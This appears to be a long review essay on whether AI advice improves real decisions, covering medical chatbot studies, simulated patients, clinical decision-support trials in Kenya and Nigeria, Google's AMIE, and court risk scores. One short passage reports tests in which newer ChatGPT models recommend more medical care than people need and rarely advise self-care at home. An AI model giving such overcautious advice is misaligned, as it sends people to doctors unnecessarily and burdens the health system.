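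The two participants who received opposite advice about a subarachnoid haemorrhage both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues treat the case as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. It may equally be an example of missing information, since the speed of onset is the most important clue. Telling someone with these symptoms to lie down in a dark room was still unsafe, because a stiff neck alone is enough reason to investigate under the Ottawa rule.

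The models also made mistakes with the information they had. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Across all conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. All three models had done far better when given the full scenario.

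Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Those answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". The models showed this knowledge when they received the whole scenario. But in conversation, about two thirds of their suggestions were wrong, and a participant without medical training had no obvious way to tell which ones.

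*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers some evidence that laypeople find it difficult to judge the quality of AI answers. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. Ten mostly young raters can't represent patients in general, but the result fits what Bean's participants did.

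### How much of the loss is due to the user?

Raman and colleagues break this loss down into steps, from 95% to 83%, 64% and finally 34%. The 64%, their score just before the user's choice, is hard to reconcile with Bean's own results, in which the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 68.6% of conversations. Raman and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 64%, so they may have selected or scored the conversations differently.

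The discrepancy affects their conclusion that better benchmarks could close about half the gap. If we use Bean's average instead of the 64%, the steps before the user's choice account for 26 points of the gap and the user's choice for about 35, so better benchmarks could close about 43% of it.

A larger problem, which Raman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the size of each step depends on the order in which the evaluator takes them. The losses behave more like multiplication than subtraction. On Raman's figures, patients' wording keeps 87% of the correct answers, the longer conversation keeps 77% of what is left, and the user keeps 53% of that:

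$$0.95 \times 0.87 \times 0.77 \times 0.53 \approx 0.34$$

The order of the steps doesn't change their product, but a step removes more points when it comes earlier because it applies to a larger number. Suppose the evaluator had started with the user's choice, by showing people the model's answer to the doctors' full text. If people kept 53% of the correct answers, that step alone would lower the score from 95% to about 50%.

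| Step | Points lost in Raman's order | Points lost if the user's choice comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' wording | 12 | 6 |
| Several messages | 19 | 10 |
| User makes the choice | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 61 | 61 |

The total for wording and conversation stays constant if those two steps only trade places with each other. When the user's choice moves to the front of the order, the total falls from 31 points to 16, or about a quarter of the gap. This contradicts Raman and colleagues' statement that the total stays constant whatever the order.

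The second column assumes that people would keep the same proportion of correct suggestions however good the conversation was. They might keep more if the model gave one clear answer instead of two or three candidates. Some participants may also have named a relevant condition from their own knowledge, so the 53% doesn't measure only trust in the model. An evaluator could measure the effect directly by giving some participants the model's answer to the complete scenario and asking them what they would do.

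### Would ill people and newer models do better?

Bean's participants were paid a fixed £2.25 to act out medical scenarios. A person who is really ill can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or fail to notice a symptom. Acting doesn't easily explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who were also acting. But it could have widened the gap between how the models performed alone and how people performed when using them.

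Naming a condition is also different from acting safely. Someone who mistakes gallstones for appendicitis and sees a doctor urgently may still get the right care. When measured by level of care, the average loss between model and user shrinks from about 60 points to a little over 12, and for Llama 3 the loss could be due to chance. The naming score also favors longer answers, because one correct condition is enough. A model that listed five possibilities would have had several more chances to be right than a participant who named one.

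Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. They expected newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The closest study to a repeat with ill people is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers invited Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 participants to five versions of the chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used standard questions from medical training, and two used questions the model chose.

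All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one. The final list of up to five diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to make their own lists from the same transcripts. The model's lists were correct more often than the clinicians', mainly when the clinicians lacked confidence in their answers. However, the clinicians had only the transcripts and couldn't question the participants.

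This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the information people leave out. It measures what the model concluded, so it should be compared with the 66% to 73% of conversations in Bean's experiment in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, not the 34% of users who named one. The scoring rules also differ. Bean accepted any condition from a list that four doctors had compiled, while Breda required a match with one reported diagnosis. Only 1,228 of Breda's 13,917 participants reported one, and people whose symptoms went away before they saw anyone would be missing from that group.

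*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also found benefits from a more structured conversation. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. They compared a plain chatbot with two agents that help people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the agents more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. Participants who used the agents more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again. However, Bean's GPT-4o users also viewed chatbots favorably, and they had done no better than the control group.

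Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is closer to Bean's design. It used vignettes and randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine. According to its registry entry, the trial finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. Its results would show whether a newer model and a different population change the outcome.

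Newer models may recommend more care than people need. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on tests of ChatGPT models up to GPT-5 by the researcher Marvin Kopka and colleagues. In these tests, which involved no users, 70% of the models' errors were on cases where people could have treated themselves at home, and most models never recommended doing so. Bean's participants made the opposite mistake and underestimated the urgency of their problems. Cautious advice might therefore correct some users' complacency, or it might send many people to a doctor unnecessarily. The models Bean tested had no clear effect on how urgent participants thought their problems were.

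### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Testing with people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated users would give the same results. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and was instructed to use lay language, invent no symptoms and answer the same two questions. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human results.

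A test that overestimates how well people do could still be useful if it showed which scenarios they find hard. For each model, the researchers compared human and simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users do 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people do too. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results were essentially useless for predicting which scenarios people would find hard.

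These slopes are imprecise, with margins of ±0.25 to ±0.51, because each is based on only ten scenarios. The slopes for level of care may also understate the connection between simulated and human results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. Human scores fell more often between these extremes, which flattens the line even if both groups find the same scenarios hard. The simulated users' lack of variation is a serious fault in itself, since a hospital needs to know how many patients will choose the wrong level of care.

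Training a simulator on real conversations can help, as Chang and colleagues found with exam questions. Bean and colleagues only prompted their simulated patients, adapting the prompt from CRAFT-MD, a benchmark of simulated doctor-patient conversations. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do worse in CRAFT-MD's conversations than on static vignettes. Simulated patients can therefore show that conversation is harder for a model, but may not predict how much harder it will be with real people, or in which cases.

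Niu and colleagues built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people. Twelve models interviewed them, and an AI evaluator deducted marks for specified faults. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 3.76 out of 5. It scored 4.99 for its questioning skills but only 2.48 for how much of the relevant information it covered, and it omitted the patient's past medical history in 93% of consultations. Nearly all the models failed to follow up uncertain answers in more than 90% of consultations. These results suggest that current models can interview patients fluently and still miss information they need.

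Niu and colleagues had five medical experts assess 120 of the consultations to check the scoring, and the experts were largely satisfied. Their approval supports the marking scheme, but it doesn't show how the same models perform with real patients. The records also come from critical care, where many patients could not have used a chatbot. *MTDiag* (2026), another benchmark built partly from hospital records, therefore excludes people who are unconscious, intubated or in agonizing pain. Its simulated patients run on a model made to imitate chatbot users, because people talk differently to a chatbot than to a doctor.

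### A convincing patient can be a poor predictor

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, tested how realistic simulated patients seem. They had GPT-4o play patients with respiratory problems and showed 50 psychology students ten of its dialogues and ten with human patients. The students identified only 42% of the simulated dialogues. The researchers conclude that the simulated patients were often indistinguishable from real ones.

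The students could tell the dialogues apart somewhat, judging 81% of the human ones to be human, compared with 58% of the simulated ones. A short hint that computers tend to be more formal and avoid words like "um" raised the share of simulated dialogues they caught from 32% to 52%. The "real" patients were resident doctors playing a part, who would know which symptoms matter. Because all the questions came from existing transcripts, the experiment did not test how a simulated patient would respond to an AI system's questions.

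Even a simulation that seems perfectly realistic may not predict how people fare. Suppose half of all patients with a sudden headache mention the sudden onset without being asked. A simulated patient who always mentions it would seem realistic in each conversation, because many real patients do the same. But a chatbot tested on 100 such simulated patients would receive this crucial fact 100 times instead of about 50. To predict how people fare, the simulation would also have to match how often each kind of conversation occurs and what people do afterwards.

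Many checks on simulated patients cover only individual conversations. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each thing. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) checked whether simulated patients stuck to their assigned medical histories, and an AI judge found 96.6% of the 8,210 medical details they gave accurate. This check helps find faults in the simulator, but real patients may misremember their histories, so a simulator this accurate could make the system under test look better than it is.

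*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) comes closer to what an evaluator needs. It uses an AI judge to compare each simulated user with the real person in the original conversation and score how similarly they behave from 1 to 10. This score could reveal simulated users who volunteer too much information, but it doesn't show whether they would reach the same decisions as the real people. Bean and colleagues tested that by comparing final answers.

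Simulators may also need rechecking when the chatbot changes. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes research in which people unknowingly chatted with dermatologists posing as a chatbot. These people sent more messages, answered more questions and expressed more appreciation than people did with a language model. A simulator trained on conversations with a chatbot that rarely asks questions might therefore behave unrealistically with a chatbot that conducts a proper interview.

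### When doctors follow wrong advice

Early studies found that AI gave doctors little benefit, even though doctors should be better than the public at deciding what to tell a model and which suggestions to keep. According to Bean and colleagues, a randomized trial published by Goh and colleagues in 2024 found that a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. Bean and colleagues also cite two studies in which the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. In one, a study of chest X-rays, radiologists did no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis.

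Other trials have found large gains. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it. Beginners facing unfamiliar diseases may gain more than experienced doctors and have less reason to reject the model's suggestions.

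An average gain can hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects. Over-reliance is a problem for the American rule that excludes some decision support software from regulation if a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. Software can provide that basis by citing sources, but a citation may reassure a busy physician who doesn't read the source.

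Users can also make the opposite error, ignoring good advice, wherever they are free to override a system, as health workers in Nigeria and Kenya and judges in American courts are. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measured both errors by recording how often physicians who saw AI advice corrected a wrong diagnosis or abandoned a right one, and how often those who kept their diagnosis had been right. Physicians who kept their diagnosis were more often right than wrong, although individuals varied considerably. Without the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy overall differed widely between common and rare diseases, but with it, accuracy was between 47% and 50% for both.

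The cost of over-reliance depends on how often the model is wrong, so a vignette test can understate it. Let $m$ be the share of cases in which the model is right. Suppose that half of the model's wrong recommendations lead a physician to abandon a correct answer. Over-reliance then lowers overall accuracy by

$$0.5\,(1-m)$$

Suppose that in half the cases where a model is wrong, it leads physicians into an error they would otherwise have avoided. On vignettes where the model is right 95% of the time, this lowers their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss. If the same model is right on only 70% of real cases, the loss is 15 points, even though physicians trust the model no more than before.

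## Do better decisions on paper lead to better outcomes?

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In tests on stored images before it reached the clinic, it marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. American regulators approved the first system in 1998, and over the next decade the software became common in US breast screening.

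*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied 43 screening centres. After seven of them introduced computer-aided detection software, their radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. They found hardly any more cancers per 1,000 screens. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens whether or not they used the software.

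Case mix may partly explain the disappointing results. Only about five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so almost every mark the software makes is a false alarm, as with alerts at a triage desk where emergencies are rare.

Programs that list possible diagnoses, such as DXplain and Isabel, performed about as well as expert consensus but had little effect on patient care, according to Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

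### One tool in Kenya, evaluated twice

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most patients. Its decision support tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o inside the electronic medical record. When the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis, the model reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but need not follow.

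*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large evaluation, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran with its alerts hidden, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits (the abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits.

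In the main study period, the physicians found 32% fewer errors in history-taking among clinicians with the tool, 10% fewer in the choice of tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 35% to 29%. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

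The improvement depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance, and clinicians with and without it left red alerts unresolved at similar rates. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% without it. The model was the same throughout, so a vignette test of GPT-4o could not have predicted this change.

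Two deaths show how good advice can fail to reach a patient. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, seen by a clinician in the group without the tool. Alerts hidden from that clinician recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen in the group with the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

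Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

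The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided what counted as a failure.

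Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so adjustment reversed the direction of the small raw difference.

### Why adjustment reversed the direction

The two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with the tool will have more failures overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

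| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined total because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, though Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The adjusted result is the better guide because it mostly compares officers at the same clinic, but it relies on a statistical model and only 196 failures.

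The paper also reports that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The model that produced those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the average across all clinics, so this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be.

The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not rule out a worthwhile reduction, despite the abstract's conclusion that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure". The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, a large effect to expect from advice that officers could ignore. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

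Serious harm was too rare to compare between the groups. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, and simulations suggested that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

### What officers did with good advice

The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

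The physicians thought the officers' response was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Officers had rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least some of it. An officer might, for example, add the recommended test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic. A log would then show that the officer had used the advice, although the mistake remained.

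Even so, physicians who rated 2,000 visits gave better marks for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when officers had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each measure. Bilal Mateen, one of the senior researchers, called the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Physicians judged the decisions from the officers' notes, although the headline describes the higher ratings as better decisions.

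### When the judge has met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient and wrote a plan, which the worker could revise after a language model commented on it. One of the clinic's physicians then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

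The study covered 660 visits. Physicians initially always saw the original plan first because of a software error, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 491 visits after the researchers fixed the error.

In response to the model, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%, and they said after 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

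Three academic physicians who had not met the patients reviewed the plans for 59 of them, with two reviewers for each patient. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. For the same 59 patients, the physicians on site found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers picked the 59 patients from cases where the physicians on site thought the original plan especially harmful or saw a large change after revision, so the patients were not typical. The on-site estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a drop of 13 points. The reviewers disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. The academics chose the revised plan about three times as often as the original, while the physicians on site chose the original slightly more often.

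The researchers used laboratory tests to check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. They could then see which cases each plan would have found and how many tests it would have used on patients without the condition.

| | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's plan |
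|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: cases found, of 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria: tests on patients without it | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection: cases found, of 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection: tests on patients without it | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia: cases found, of 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia: tests on patients without it | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The model's advice removed some malaria tests and added others, with almost no effect on the number of cases found. The revised plan missed one more case of malaria because the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, when the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment.

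The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify them, and it estimated that 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, much like members of the public in Bean's experiment.

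Missing information explains only part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

However, the physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. They would have found only 4 of the 49 cases of anaemia, so a suggestion to test for it could be right even when the physician had not ordered a test. The health workers also saw harder cases than usual, and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

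Above all, the health workers did not treat anybody. The researchers designed the study this way for ethical reasons, so it has no outcomes that the model could have affected. The health workers may also have been more careful than usual, because no patient was pressing them for a drug and the clinic had nothing to gain from a sale.

### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues trained an early version partly on simulated conversations, with the model itself playing the doctor, the patient and a critic (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). They instructed it to answer the doctor's questions honestly when it played the patient.

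*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the final version of the study, published in *Nature*, compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in text consultations with trained actors, using 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it did better on 30 of the 32 measures rated by specialist physicians and 25 of the 26 rated by the actors. But doctors don't usually see patients by text, and they may have done worse because of it.

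The clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues took place at Beth Israel in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and the clinic sent the conversation and a summary to their doctor. A physician watched every chat by video and could stop it. One hundred patients completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who kept their appointment.

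Eight weeks later, physicians read the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the top three for 73 patients and first for 55. No supervising physician had to stop a chat, although one corrected AMIE for describing a patient's past surgery as upcoming.

The diagnostic figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgment of the doctor at the appointment. That doctor had usually been able to read AMIE's suggestions first and may have been influenced by them.

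Physician raters also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the doctors', without knowing which were which. To hide the source, the researchers shortened the longer list of diagnoses and had a language model put both plans into the same format. The raters saw no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

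AMIE beat doctors in the tests with actors, but not in the clinic. The doctors in the earlier tests lacked most of what they normally rely on, whereas those in the clinic could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's interview. The clinic version of AMIE also ran on newer models, so the result does not mean that AMIE became worse.

Patients also rated their conversations with AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, though most still rated them well. Fewer than half thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. It is not surprising that actors worry less about confidentiality, since they have no private information at stake. In a newer test with actors, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the actors said they were confident in the care in 96% of AMIE's video consultations and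 88% of the doctors', but this difference could be due to chance.

The clinic study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, so it can't show whether the chats improved anyone's care. In 75% of the surveys from doctors who had read the material, the doctor said it helped them prepare. In 57%, the doctor said it had probably or definitely changed what they did, but it is unknown whether those changes helped patients. The researchers also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients needed a computer rather than a phone, so the absence of safety stops is little evidence that AMIE would be safe for the people left out.

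### Better care or better notes?

These tools may improve care, but bad outcomes in primary care may be too rare for a trial to detect the improvement. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the Kenyan trial, makes this argument in the University of Birmingham announcement. Many primary care conditions clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may barely change what happens to most patients.

A rough calculation supports him. If the 13% reduction in treatment errors in Korom's study led to an equal reduction in treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. That is well inside the range that Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out, so their trial would probably have had similar results whether or not the rated improvements were real.

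Alternatively, the reviewers may have been rewarding better writing. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of Korom's study the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, which a reviewer can judge only from what the clinician wrote down, and the smallest was in the choice of tests, which requires the clinician to act. The American doctors in Peabody's study had also done more for the actors than their notes recorded, so a clinician could score higher just by writing more.

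An AI reviewer may overrate the tool's benefit even more than human reviewers do. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the records, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians found 12.7% fewer. They suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then graded those notes.

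The Kenyan trial also counted some specific actions, a measure that depends less on how well a note is written. It found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the misuse of malaria drugs, the diagnosis and treatment of malnutrition, or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, but the one for high blood pressure included almost 5,600 adults. Officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of patients when they had the tool and 5.5% when they did not.

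Better writing cannot explain everything, though. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient with the tool, so what patients received also changed. In Nigeria, the health workers changed more than half of their prescriptions. Abaluck and colleagues also looked into why the academic reviewers liked the revised plans so much more than the physicians on site did. The difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model had led health workers to change these patients' plans, and the academics expected more benefit from the additional care than the physicians did.

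That disagreement is about medicine, not writing. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to future strokes and heart attacks. The physicians on site may have doubted that a patient who had come about something else would keep taking blood pressure tablets. The researchers had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble, yet their sample reply begins with an instruction to the health worker to recheck and manage it.

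Better notes probably explain much of the improvement in history-taking. The ratings for diagnosis and treatment could reflect real benefits, but two weeks of follow-up would be too short to tell. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents harm over years, so a two-week outcome would miss most of the benefit.

Poor care can also produce better short-term outcomes. In Korom's study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. The first group may have been less likely to go elsewhere because they got the drugs they wanted. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore appear to make care worse if an evaluator counted only whether patients went elsewhere.

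## Courts and law offices: does the institution act on the advice?

American courts were using risk scores long before clinics had language models. Researchers have studied these scores with written cases, with past records and in live use. A pretrial score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Most scores add up points for factors such as age and criminal record. The judge sees the score along with the rest of the case and is free to ignore it, as the clinical officers in Kenya were.

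### Predicting rearrest from a written profile

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and gave each 25 short profiles of defendants. Each profile listed the defendant's age, race, gender, alleged offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Participants estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely the defendant was to miss court or be rearrested if released. The researchers randomly chose 304 participants to see a statistical model's prediction as well.

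These were not pure vignettes, because the profiles described real people whom courts had released. Green and Chen therefore knew what each defendant had gone on to do, and paid participants for accuracy. Each prediction earned

$$1-(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A false positive was a defendant who kept to the terms but whom the participant had put on the high side of 50%.

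| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The advice helped participants, but they would have done better to copy it. Of the 156 who described how they had used the prediction, only ten said they followed it completely, and those ten earned the most. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

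The rewards also show how hard the task is. People working alone earned barely more than 0.75, the reward for always answering 50%, whatever the defendants do. In the court data, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the 500 defendants in the experiment broke them at the same rate, answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people earned with the model's help.

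Participants also used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the advice's influence on a scale from 0 (participants ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it). When the model's prediction was higher than the participants' own, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones.

The participants were laypeople whose only task was to predict. A judge also has to consider what jail would do to a defendant's job or children. Green and Chen later point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) that a score could make officials give more weight to risk and less to other values, so more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

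In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 judges to sentence a fictional defendant, who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made sentences harsher for the poor defendant but not for the affluent one, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. Judges who had the assessment were less likely to sentence the affluent defendant to prison.

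This is a good use of vignettes, since real defendants who differ in wealth usually differ in much else. But every judge who received an assessment in the experiment had it in front of them during a task they had agreed to do, while a judge in a busy court may not look at it.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tested an algorithm on records of past bail decisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the 2018 simulation suggested using the algorithm to decide whom to detain could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

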